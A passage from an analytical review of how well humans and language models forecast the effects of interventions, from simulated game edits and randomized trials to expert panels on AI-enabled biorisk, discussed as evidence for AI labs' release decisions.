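capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

Suppose an edit gives a civilization two extra cities. A model scores 1 for predicting two, 0.5 for predicting three, and 0 for predicting no effect. It scores −0.5 for predicting five, even though it has the direction right. A negative score means that anyone relying on the model would have been better off assuming the edit did nothing.

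All eleven models scored below zero in the standard version of the test, and nine scored below −0.3. But most predicted the direction of effects better than chance.

| | Ordinary numerical forecasts | Direction of effects | Size of effects (capture) | Real edits versus placebos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5, the best model on size | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
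| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated limit | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

A score of zero in the first three of these columns means doing no better than, respectively, extending past trends, guessing the direction, and assuming no effect. In the fourth, it means reacting as strongly to placebos as to real edits. The last row is an estimate of what someone could score if they knew everything about the game except how future chance events will turn out.

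The models' main fault was overreaction. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the size of the real effect. ForecastBench-Sim found a different placebo result, but its placebo was an empty condition, whereas Li and colleagues described an actual change that happened to be unimportant. Their version is closer to a lab's problem, because a lab may well ask about a change to its publicity plan that would make no difference.

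The same model forecast much better with the manual in the third row, which combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. Its score on size improved from one of the weaker ones to better than any unaided model's, and it nearly stopped reacting to placebos.

Models did better in a setting closer to ordinary business. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) used historical call records to simulate the call centers of 14 fictional banks, and had ten models forecast the effects of changes such as cutting staff or introducing an AI voice agent. They replayed the same calls for each option, so luck could not explain the differences between options. The nine models that completed enough of the test all easily beat a forecast of no effect, and on average they got the direction of every effect right.

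But they overestimated three effects. They predicted that a voice agent would raise the share of callers who had to call again by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but the simulated increase was 0.10. They predicted that offering to call customers back would cut waiting times by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but the simulated reduction was 0.2 seconds. They overestimated the effect of AI assistance to staff by 5% to 47%. Siddiqui and Perera suspect that inflated claims in the vendors' materials misled the models. That could explain why the models overestimated the benefits, but not the extra repeat calls, which are a drawback of the voice agent that vendors have no reason to exaggerate. A lab should expect the same problem if its forecasters' information comes mostly from people who favor one option.

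Siddiqui and Perera also checked whether the ranking of models would hold outside the simulation. They gave 12 models disguised descriptions of 33 real changes, about half of them software teams adopting AI coding tools. The simulated and real rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.50 to 0.92, and the match may partly reflect how well each model judges its own uncertainty. Only six of the real changes came from randomized trials. For the rest, the effect was measured as the difference between before and after, which includes the effects of anything else that happened in the meantime.

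This is good evidence that a simulation can help choose between forecasters. It doesn't show how large their errors about real changes will be, and even the best available forecaster can exaggerate.

### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

On ordinary questions about the real world, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. People still did better individually, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. The bots also varied widely in quality, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

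The comparison with superforecasters is less certain. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test of real-world questions. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has not found that AI models match them in its work for clients, though it admits its sample is small.

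Forecasters in these contests predict events. In the spring round of the Metaculus contest, for example, they predicted how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. They don't need to know what would change either outcome.

Li and colleagues conclude that success on ordinary questions does not reliably extend to predicting interventions, but their figures are somewhat more mixed. Across the eleven models, the ranking by ordinary numerical forecasts has a fairly strong correlation with the ranking by capture (about 0.75) but a much weaker one with the ranking by direction (about 0.27). GLM-5.3, for example, made the best ordinary numerical forecasts and came second on size, but only eighth on direction. The stronger correlation may not mean much, because when every model overreacts, a model can improve its capture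 score just by changing its forecasts less.

Another experiment tested whether the models gave useful advice. An AI agent playing Freeciv made a plan, and four models suggested improvements. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the average game score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, respectively, compared with plans the agent revised by itself. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered the score by 0.66, although Kimi was better than either of them at ordinary forecasts. The experiment used only 36 worlds and followed each plan for 20 turns, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a lab that chose an AI adviser by its ordinary forecasting scores could choose badly.

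### From games to model releases

The simulated worlds have fixed rules, and much of the forecasters' success came from learning them. The superforecasters could look up how rivers work in Civilization, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly once it had a manual. Forecasters have no such manual for how AI companies respond to a competitor's launch. A major release can also change the rules, for instance by persuading investors to fund companies they would previously have rejected, so even a careful study of earlier launches may be out of date.

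Practice is another large advantage of forecasting in simulated worlds. Karger could start from 300 histories of similar civilizations. A forecaster who wants to know how often real AI companies release their own models sooner than planned after a rival's launch has at most a few dozen major releases to study, and those took place in very different conditions.

The simulated rivals are also unusually easy to predict. Freeciv's computer players follow written rules, and the reports in Li and colleagues' test include each civilization's research aims and whether it is preparing for war. AI companies keep such plans secret and change them when they learn what a competitor is doing. If a lab announced a six-month delay, a rival might use the time for more safety testing, or it might hurry to release first. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in their games may not carry over to worlds with adaptive,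 human-like opponents, and acceleration risk comes largely from such opponents.

None of the results tests whether forecasters can avoid selection effects, either. Everyone in these studies knows that a researcher made the change, so forecasters had no reason to infer a hidden weakness in the Inca when their river dried up. When a lab delays a model, forecasters often can infer something from the decision. Lee and colleagues could test this ability with their observational questions once they release them. They could give forecasters the same game and the same change of government, tell some that the civilization chose the change and others that a researcher imposed it, and check whether the two sets of answers differ by the right amount.

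For a lab, the most practical worry is that forecasters may misjudge the size of an effect. Suppose a panel predicts that a delay would cut the chance that a rival rushes out a model from 50% to 20%. If the panel exaggerates as much as the language models did about repeat calls, the real reduction is about 6 percentage points instead of 30. The lab can't correct for this by dividing every forecast by five, because the same models were nearly right about some other changes. It would need to know how its own forecasters err on similar questions. The published FOCUS results don't provide this for human forecasters because they only compare the teams with one another. Having people forecast the results of real experiments can measure such errors directly.

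## Forecasts of randomized experiments

A randomized experiment lets researchers score causal forecasts in the real world. Suppose a health service has 1,000 patients due for a vaccine and tosses a coin for each one to decide who gets a reminder letter. About 500 get a letter, and 40% of them come in for the vaccine, compared with 34% of the others. Because the coin tosses make the two groups similar on average, the patients without letters show roughly how the patients with letters would have behaved without them, though nobody learns what any single patient would have done. The letter's estimated effect is 6 percentage points, so a forecaster who predicted 10 points missed by 4.

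The coin also removes the selection effect, because a toss reveals nothing about the patient. But the measured effect is still only an estimate. With 500 patients in each group, chance typically moves it by about 3 points. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect and SE the standard error (the typical size of the chance error), the expected squared miss is

(f − τ)² + SE².

The forecaster controls only the first part, as with the Brier score, so a small experiment can make a good forecaster look bad.

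### Sign, rank and size

A forecaster can be right about an effect's *sign* (whether a change helps or hurts), its *rank* (which of several changes has the largest effect) or its *size*.

Predicting what will happen under one option is different from each of these. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, give the example of an experiment in which researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers and counted how many the strangers returned.

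| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for wallets containing $94 exactly. But they expected adding the $94 to lower the return rate by 3 points, and it raised the rate by 27. If the researchers had only handed out wallets with $94 in them, the experiment would have confirmed the economists' forecast without revealing their error about the money's effect.

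A forecast of an effect is closer to the truth than a forecast of "no effect" only if it has the right sign and is less than double the true effect, and many experts make forecasts that don't meet both conditions.

### Paying people to press keys

In 2015, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had nearly 10,000 online workers press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point each time. They randomly assigned each worker to one of 18 treatments, which used different motivators, including bonuses, comparisons with other workers and donations to charity. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), they gave academics the average scores for three of the treatments and asked them to predict the other 15. Of the 314 academics they contacted, 208 predicted all 15.

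The experts' average forecast missed by 94 points per treatment, or about 5% of a typical score, and correlated with the results at 0.77. It ranked the six treatments that offered workers no money for themselves correctly. Its only miss of more than 200 points was for a very low bonus. *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), a companion paper, probably explains why: many of the experts wrongly expected small payments to weaken motivation.

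Individual experts did much worse, and 96% of them were less accurate than the average of the whole group. A single expert missed by 169 points on average. Averaging five experts reduced this to 114 and averaging 20 reduced it to 99, which is nearly as good as using all 208. DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a model in which

forecast = result + shared error + personal bias + random noise.

Averaging forecasts tends to cancel random errors and opposing biases, but the error that forecasters share remains however many people a lab asks. This is why the last 188 experts added so little.

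Expertise made little difference to accuracy. Professors with more citations were no more accurate, nor were people who had published on the topic of a treatment. Academics predicted the sizes of the effects better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts (1 would be a perfect ordering). Many of the workers guessed too low for every treatment, which made their size estimates worse without changing the order. Past accuracy was a better guide than credentials. The researchers identified the most promising fifth of the students, partly by their accuracy on other treatments, and this group beat the typical expert by 15%.

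These conditions favored forecasters. The treatments differed by about one paragraph of instructions, and the three known results showed how strongly workers responded to money. A lab considering whether to delay a release has no such results for similar options.

### Gyms and government letters

Forecasters had more trouble ranking programs in a large experiment on exercise. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of four-week programs to get gym members to exercise more, and impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered tiny rewards for returning after a missed workout.

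*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that 90 practitioners from behavioral science companies predicted the effects of 53 programs no more accurately than a model that predicted no effect for any of them. Many of the programs did work, so the most likely reason is that practitioners often predicted more than double the true effect. Ranking the programs was probably hard because they were so similar. Predicting which of two text messages will bring more people to the gym, for example, is much harder than predicting whether a generous bonus will motivate people more than no bonus.

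Forecasters may overestimate effects partly because they read published studies, which tend to report larger ones. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 randomized trials run by two US "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters and forms for governments. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the difference is due to selective publication, since journals are more likely to print impressive results. Most people who forecast the nudge units' results guessed too high, but practitioners who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated. They had probably seen many disappointing trials that never reached a journal.

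Forecasters don't always take disappointing results into account. In an experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023), students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted the effects of a program in a field trial. The researchers told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect, but this barely changed their forecasts, which were far too optimistic. People who called themselves experts on the subject were especially resistant to changing theirs.

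DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found the same bias across a much wider range of questions. In *Forecasting Social Science*, they analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to forecasters with good records and shrinking the forecasts. For instance, if effects on similar questions have averaged half of what forecasters predicted, a new forecast of 10 points becomes 5.

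Predicting which of two policies is better remains difficult. Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers with forecasts of research results and checked how often the forecasts were right about the better policy. Some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing, but the team describes performance on certain tasks as weak to moderate.

### AI tools and experienced developers

The trial most directly relevant to AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools helped 16 programmers work faster. The programmers maintained open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

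Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and reported their times. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

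METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. It told them about the study's design, the projects, and how many of the developers had used AI tools before.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
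| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI made the developers slower, but every group's average forecast was that it would make them faster. The developers' average forecast missed by 43 percentage points and the economists' by 58, while a forecast of no effect would have missed by 19.

The study had only 16 developers, so its measurement is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in time, and one alternative calculation gives a somewhat wider interval. The tools may have made little difference on average, but it is much less likely that they saved anything like 38% of the developers' time. The evidence that the experts were wrong about the size of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were wrong about its direction.

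Averaging the forecasts of 88 experts did not help because much of their error was shared. The two groups had different training but almost identical average forecasts. They may have relied on the same earlier studies. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, and the experts' forecasts fall about midway between those figures. But the earlier experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, while the METR developers were working on huge projects they knew extremely well. The outside view can mislead when past cases differ in important ways. Shrinking the forecasts would have reduced the error, but they would still have predicted a speedup when the result was a slowdown.

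METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked, and it was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The experts had heard about the projects, so they could have anticipated some of these factors.

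METR paid most experts up to $50 for accurately guessing the time tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. The payment fell with the square of an expert's error, but never below zero. Becker and colleagues admit that the formula is not proper because of this floor, meaning that an expert could sometimes expect to earn more by not giving her honest guess. Suppose she thought the answer was equally likely to be 1 or 4. Her honest guess would be the average, 2.5, which is so far from either answer that she would earn nothing. If she guessed 1, she would have an even chance of earning $50. Few experts can have been that uncertain, so the flaw probably did little harm.

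The developers were much better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help most, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings and slowed them down most where they had predicted the smallest. METR warns that it had too little data to be confident about such comparisons between parts of the sample. If the pattern is real, the forecasts could have helped a manager choose which tasks to give to AI, even though they were wrong about whether it saved time overall.

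Doing the work hardly corrected the developers' beliefs. They still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, because they had done each task only once, either with AI or without it, and could not compare the two. Staff who look back on a release also see only one outcome, and their experience may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

### The answer changes with the tools

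METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the tasks developers submitted, but the study can't measure how much AI helps with the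 tasks they held back.

The 18% saving is close to the 24% that developers had predicted for tools from early 2025, though their forecast was still wrong for those older tools. So a lab can't measure its forecasters' errors about AI once and rely on the result for years.

METR has considered several remedies, including running shorter experiments with higher pay and giving everyone the same tasks. It also uses surveys, but those depend on the same kind of judgment that was wrong in the first trial. In a METR (2026) survey from May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier result.

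### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Language models can also forecast experiments, and can do so cheaply by the thousand. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a range of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the difference between the simulated averages was the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

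Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be far off about their size. If a model predicted exactly three times the true effect in every experiment, its correlation would be 1. GPT-4 systematically exaggerated the effects. It also performed much worse outside surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that its predictions had low correlations with the results of field experiments.

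Two other tests are consistent with these results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4 roughly matched the combined forecast of 119 experts on one large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the experts. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) found that a model correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments from economics papers. It did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Some of the papers may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score.

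*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) deals with that problem and measures size directly. Vivalt gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomized. She tested each model only on results that came out after its training data ended. The full sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, and the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 of them from 21 papers.

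Half of Astra's forecasts were within about 0.05 standard deviations of the result. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. Most of the effects were small, though, so the comparison with simple rules is more informative.

| | Average squared error | After removing chance error in the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
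| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers the effects for which Vivalt had a standard error, and subtracts the square of that standard error from each squared forecast error. By that measure, Astra's error was about 62% lower than the error from forecasting no effect.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. This is an advantage over the people in DellaVigna and Vivalt's study, among whom higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

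These results are much better than those from the Freeciv strategy game, where every unaided model did worse than a forecast of no effect. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because even GPT-5.1 beat a forecast of no effect in Vivalt's study. The questions are probably also more familiar to the models, since economists have published thousands of experiments on things like prices and cash payments, while little has been written about the effects of editing a saved game.

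Vivalt did not have people forecast the same effects as the models, so her study can't show whether a lab should prefer a model to a human panel. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and their effects may be easier to forecast. Models tended to do better when the plan was longer, so a lab might get better forecasts by describing its options in detail.

### From individuals to an industry

Of the three skills, ranking has the best support, provided that several forecasters contribute and the options differ substantially. A lab with ten possible launch plans could reasonably use a panel to discard the worst few. But when there are only two options, ranking them means predicting the sign of the difference, and the wallet and METR results show that whole groups of experts can get it wrong. Estimates of effect size deserve the least trust, unless the lab knows how the same forecasters have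 erred on similar questions.

Doing well on all of these experiments still wouldn't show that a forecaster can predict the main effects of a release. The experiments measured how individuals behaved over minutes, weeks or months. In most of them, treating one person had little effect on anyone else. For example, rewarding a gym member for coming back doesn't change how often a stranger exercises.

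A lab could randomize parts of its own rollout and score forecasts of how access changes users' behavior. Researchers have also run trials of whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, with mixed results, according to Becker and colleagues. Such trials can estimate how much a model improves participants' performance, but the number of attacks that follow a release also depends on who tries to carry one out and how governments respond.

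Rival labs are even harder to study with randomized experiments. When one company launches a model, all its competitors find out on the same day, so there is no comparison group of competitors that don't know about the launch. Competitors also respond to one another, and an experiment on thousands of separate users would not measure those responses.

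## Conditional forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk and safeguards

Trials can't show how much an AI model changes the chance of an epidemic, so a lab that wants a figure has to rely on judgment. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected such judgments for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the closest published analogue to a question about the effects of a release. They asked how dangerous capable AI would be with and without safeguards, which is much of what a lab needs to know before a release, but they did not ask about any particular model.

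### The panel and its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* drew on a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

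The forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the forecast for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Other questions assumed that AI had enabled many non-experts to make live influenza virus, but that safeguards were in place.

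| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers to the capability questions were similar. Although the percentages are small, an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

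The second figure is oddly higher than the third, even though half of all non-experts being able to make a virus sounds far more dangerous than a good score on a test. The gap may be due to chance, since these are medians from a few dozen people, or the test may have made the experts imagine an AI with many other abilities. Either way, a lab shouldn't read much into small differences between such forecasts.

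### What the fivefold increase means

The experts' forecasts were conditional on a test result, which can only be evidence of something that might start an epidemic. When TIME reported the study in July 2025, its headline that AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely" treated the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% as the effect of AI's new ability.

An invented example shows how much of the increase could come from treating the result as evidence of how useful AI is. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI in early 2026 will be a useful laboratory coach. If it is, it has an 80% chance of matching the virologists, and the risk of an epidemic is 2.3%. If not, those figures are 5% and 0.1%. Before seeing any result, the expert puts the risk at 0.1 × 2.3% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.32%. If AI then matches the virologists, the chance that it is a useful coach rises from 10% to 64%, and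 the risk rises to 1.5%.

Those figures are almost exactly the study's medians, but the score itself has no effect in this example. A developer could raise a poor coach's score by training it to memorize the answers, and this wouldn't make anyone more dangerous.

The baseline of 0.3% is also not the risk in a world without capable AI. It is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes the possibility that AI passes the test:

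P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X).

An expert who gave exactly the median answers could not have put the chance of AI passing by early 2026 above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. If she had put it at 10%, the implied risk without a pass would be about 0.17%, and the increase would be ninefold rather than fivefold.

The forecasts also don't directly measure the effect of a release decision, because their condition concerns AI in general rather than one company's model. Holding back a model would remove much less than 1.2 points of risk if three rivals already offered equally capable ones. If no rival had one, the release might matter a great deal, particularly if the lab published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), since it could not take them back.

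A lab can reasonably infer that the experts regarded this test as a serious warning sign. That is a good reason to examine a model closely after it passes, but the lab can't infer from this how much risk a release would add.

The same difficulty affects broader forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute cautions that the comparison only partly shows how much risk rapid progress adds. For example, progress might be slow because governments had regulated AI strictly, which could also lower the risk in other ways.

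### Breaking the risk into steps

Forecasters can get closer to a causal estimate by spelling out how AI would lead to an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups, using a model with six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

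Righetti then changed the inputs that AI might affect. The largest change raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%. Together, the changes raised the estimated annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

This difference is a causal estimate because Righetti imposed the change and held the other inputs fixed, rather than asking what a test result would reveal. It could still be badly wrong, since the 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they had seen Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model's main advantage is that people can dispute each input separately and replace some of the guesses with trial results.

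Another approach is to ask for many conditional forecasts and compare those that differ in only one respect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) attributes this suggestion to forecasting experts. A lab might ask for the risk given each combination of AI ability, safeguards and screening laws, then compare combinations that differ only in the safeguards. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI forecaster. The lab would still have to think of the right factors. AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

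### The effect of safeguards

The pair of forecasts about safeguards, 1.25% and 0.4%, is more useful to a lab. Both assume that half of non-experts can make influenza virus with AI's help, so the difference between them doesn't come from news about what AI can do. The experts considered two groups of measures. The first would require companies to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, and would add protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The second would legally require companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material in major economies to check their customers and orders.

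Together, the measures removed about nine-tenths of the forecast increase over the baseline. The experts probably took the question to be about the measures' effects, which would make this nearly a causal estimate. But they may also have considered why the measures were in place. A government might make screening compulsory because it had just discovered a plot. The law would then be a sign of danger, and the forecast would understate its benefit. Or the law might be a sign of a competent government that was also good at catching terrorists, and the forecast would overstate the benefit. Asking the experts to "suppose that governments adopt screening for reasons unrelated to the level of threat" would have removed some of this ambiguity.

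A lab also can't attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards. It can protect its model against jailbreaking and keep the weights private, but it can't stop a rival from publishing a model or compel DNA suppliers to screen orders. To decide whether to delay a release until its safeguards improve, it would need a forecast in which only those safeguards change.

### A condition that came true early

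Waiting until 2028 will reveal little about the accuracy of these risk estimates. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, it would take about 57 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favor the first by two to one. A single epidemic would favor the second by five to one, but by then it would be too late for the forecast to serve its purpose.

The experts and superforecasters also predicted when AI would reach each capability, and some of those forecasts could be checked within months. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The survey ended in February 2025, according to TIME. By April, the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. *Emerging technologies transforming the future of global biosecurity* notes that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed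 94% of virologists with doctorates on the test. AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

If the experts' conditional forecasts described what they would believe after a pass, their forecasts for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. The institute planned to check this by surveying the same people again, but doesn't appear to have published the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of another panel, which the institute began planning in August 2025. The panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

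The second panel had different members, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. Some members may not have known about the test result, and others may have expected companies to add safeguards. Their estimates also varied widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Still, the fivefold increase did not appear in the second panel's forecasts, the only place where it could have been observed.

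That panel also forecast the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

| | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
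| Share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test but overestimated how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work. An AI lab could not have corrected both errors by assuming that forecasters always underestimate AI.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also gave forecasts conditional on the results of future trials. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. A trial result is much more direct evidence of the danger than a test score, because a trial measures how much AI adds to people's ability.

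### Forecasters' record on AI progress

The late date for the virology test was part of a wider pattern. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to advances that AI later made.

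| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts assigned these results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were also surprised. The four questions are not really independent tests, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have gotten all four wrong.

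The same participants overestimated progress in other technologies, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the error. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but neither beat simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such assumptions work well.

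It also found that people's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with all of their measured views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A lab therefore can't settle a disagreement about long-run danger by siding with whoever did best on short-run questions. The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody yet knows which long-run forecasts are right. The 38 questions, many of which a simple rule could easily answer, may also be too few to identify the best forecasters.

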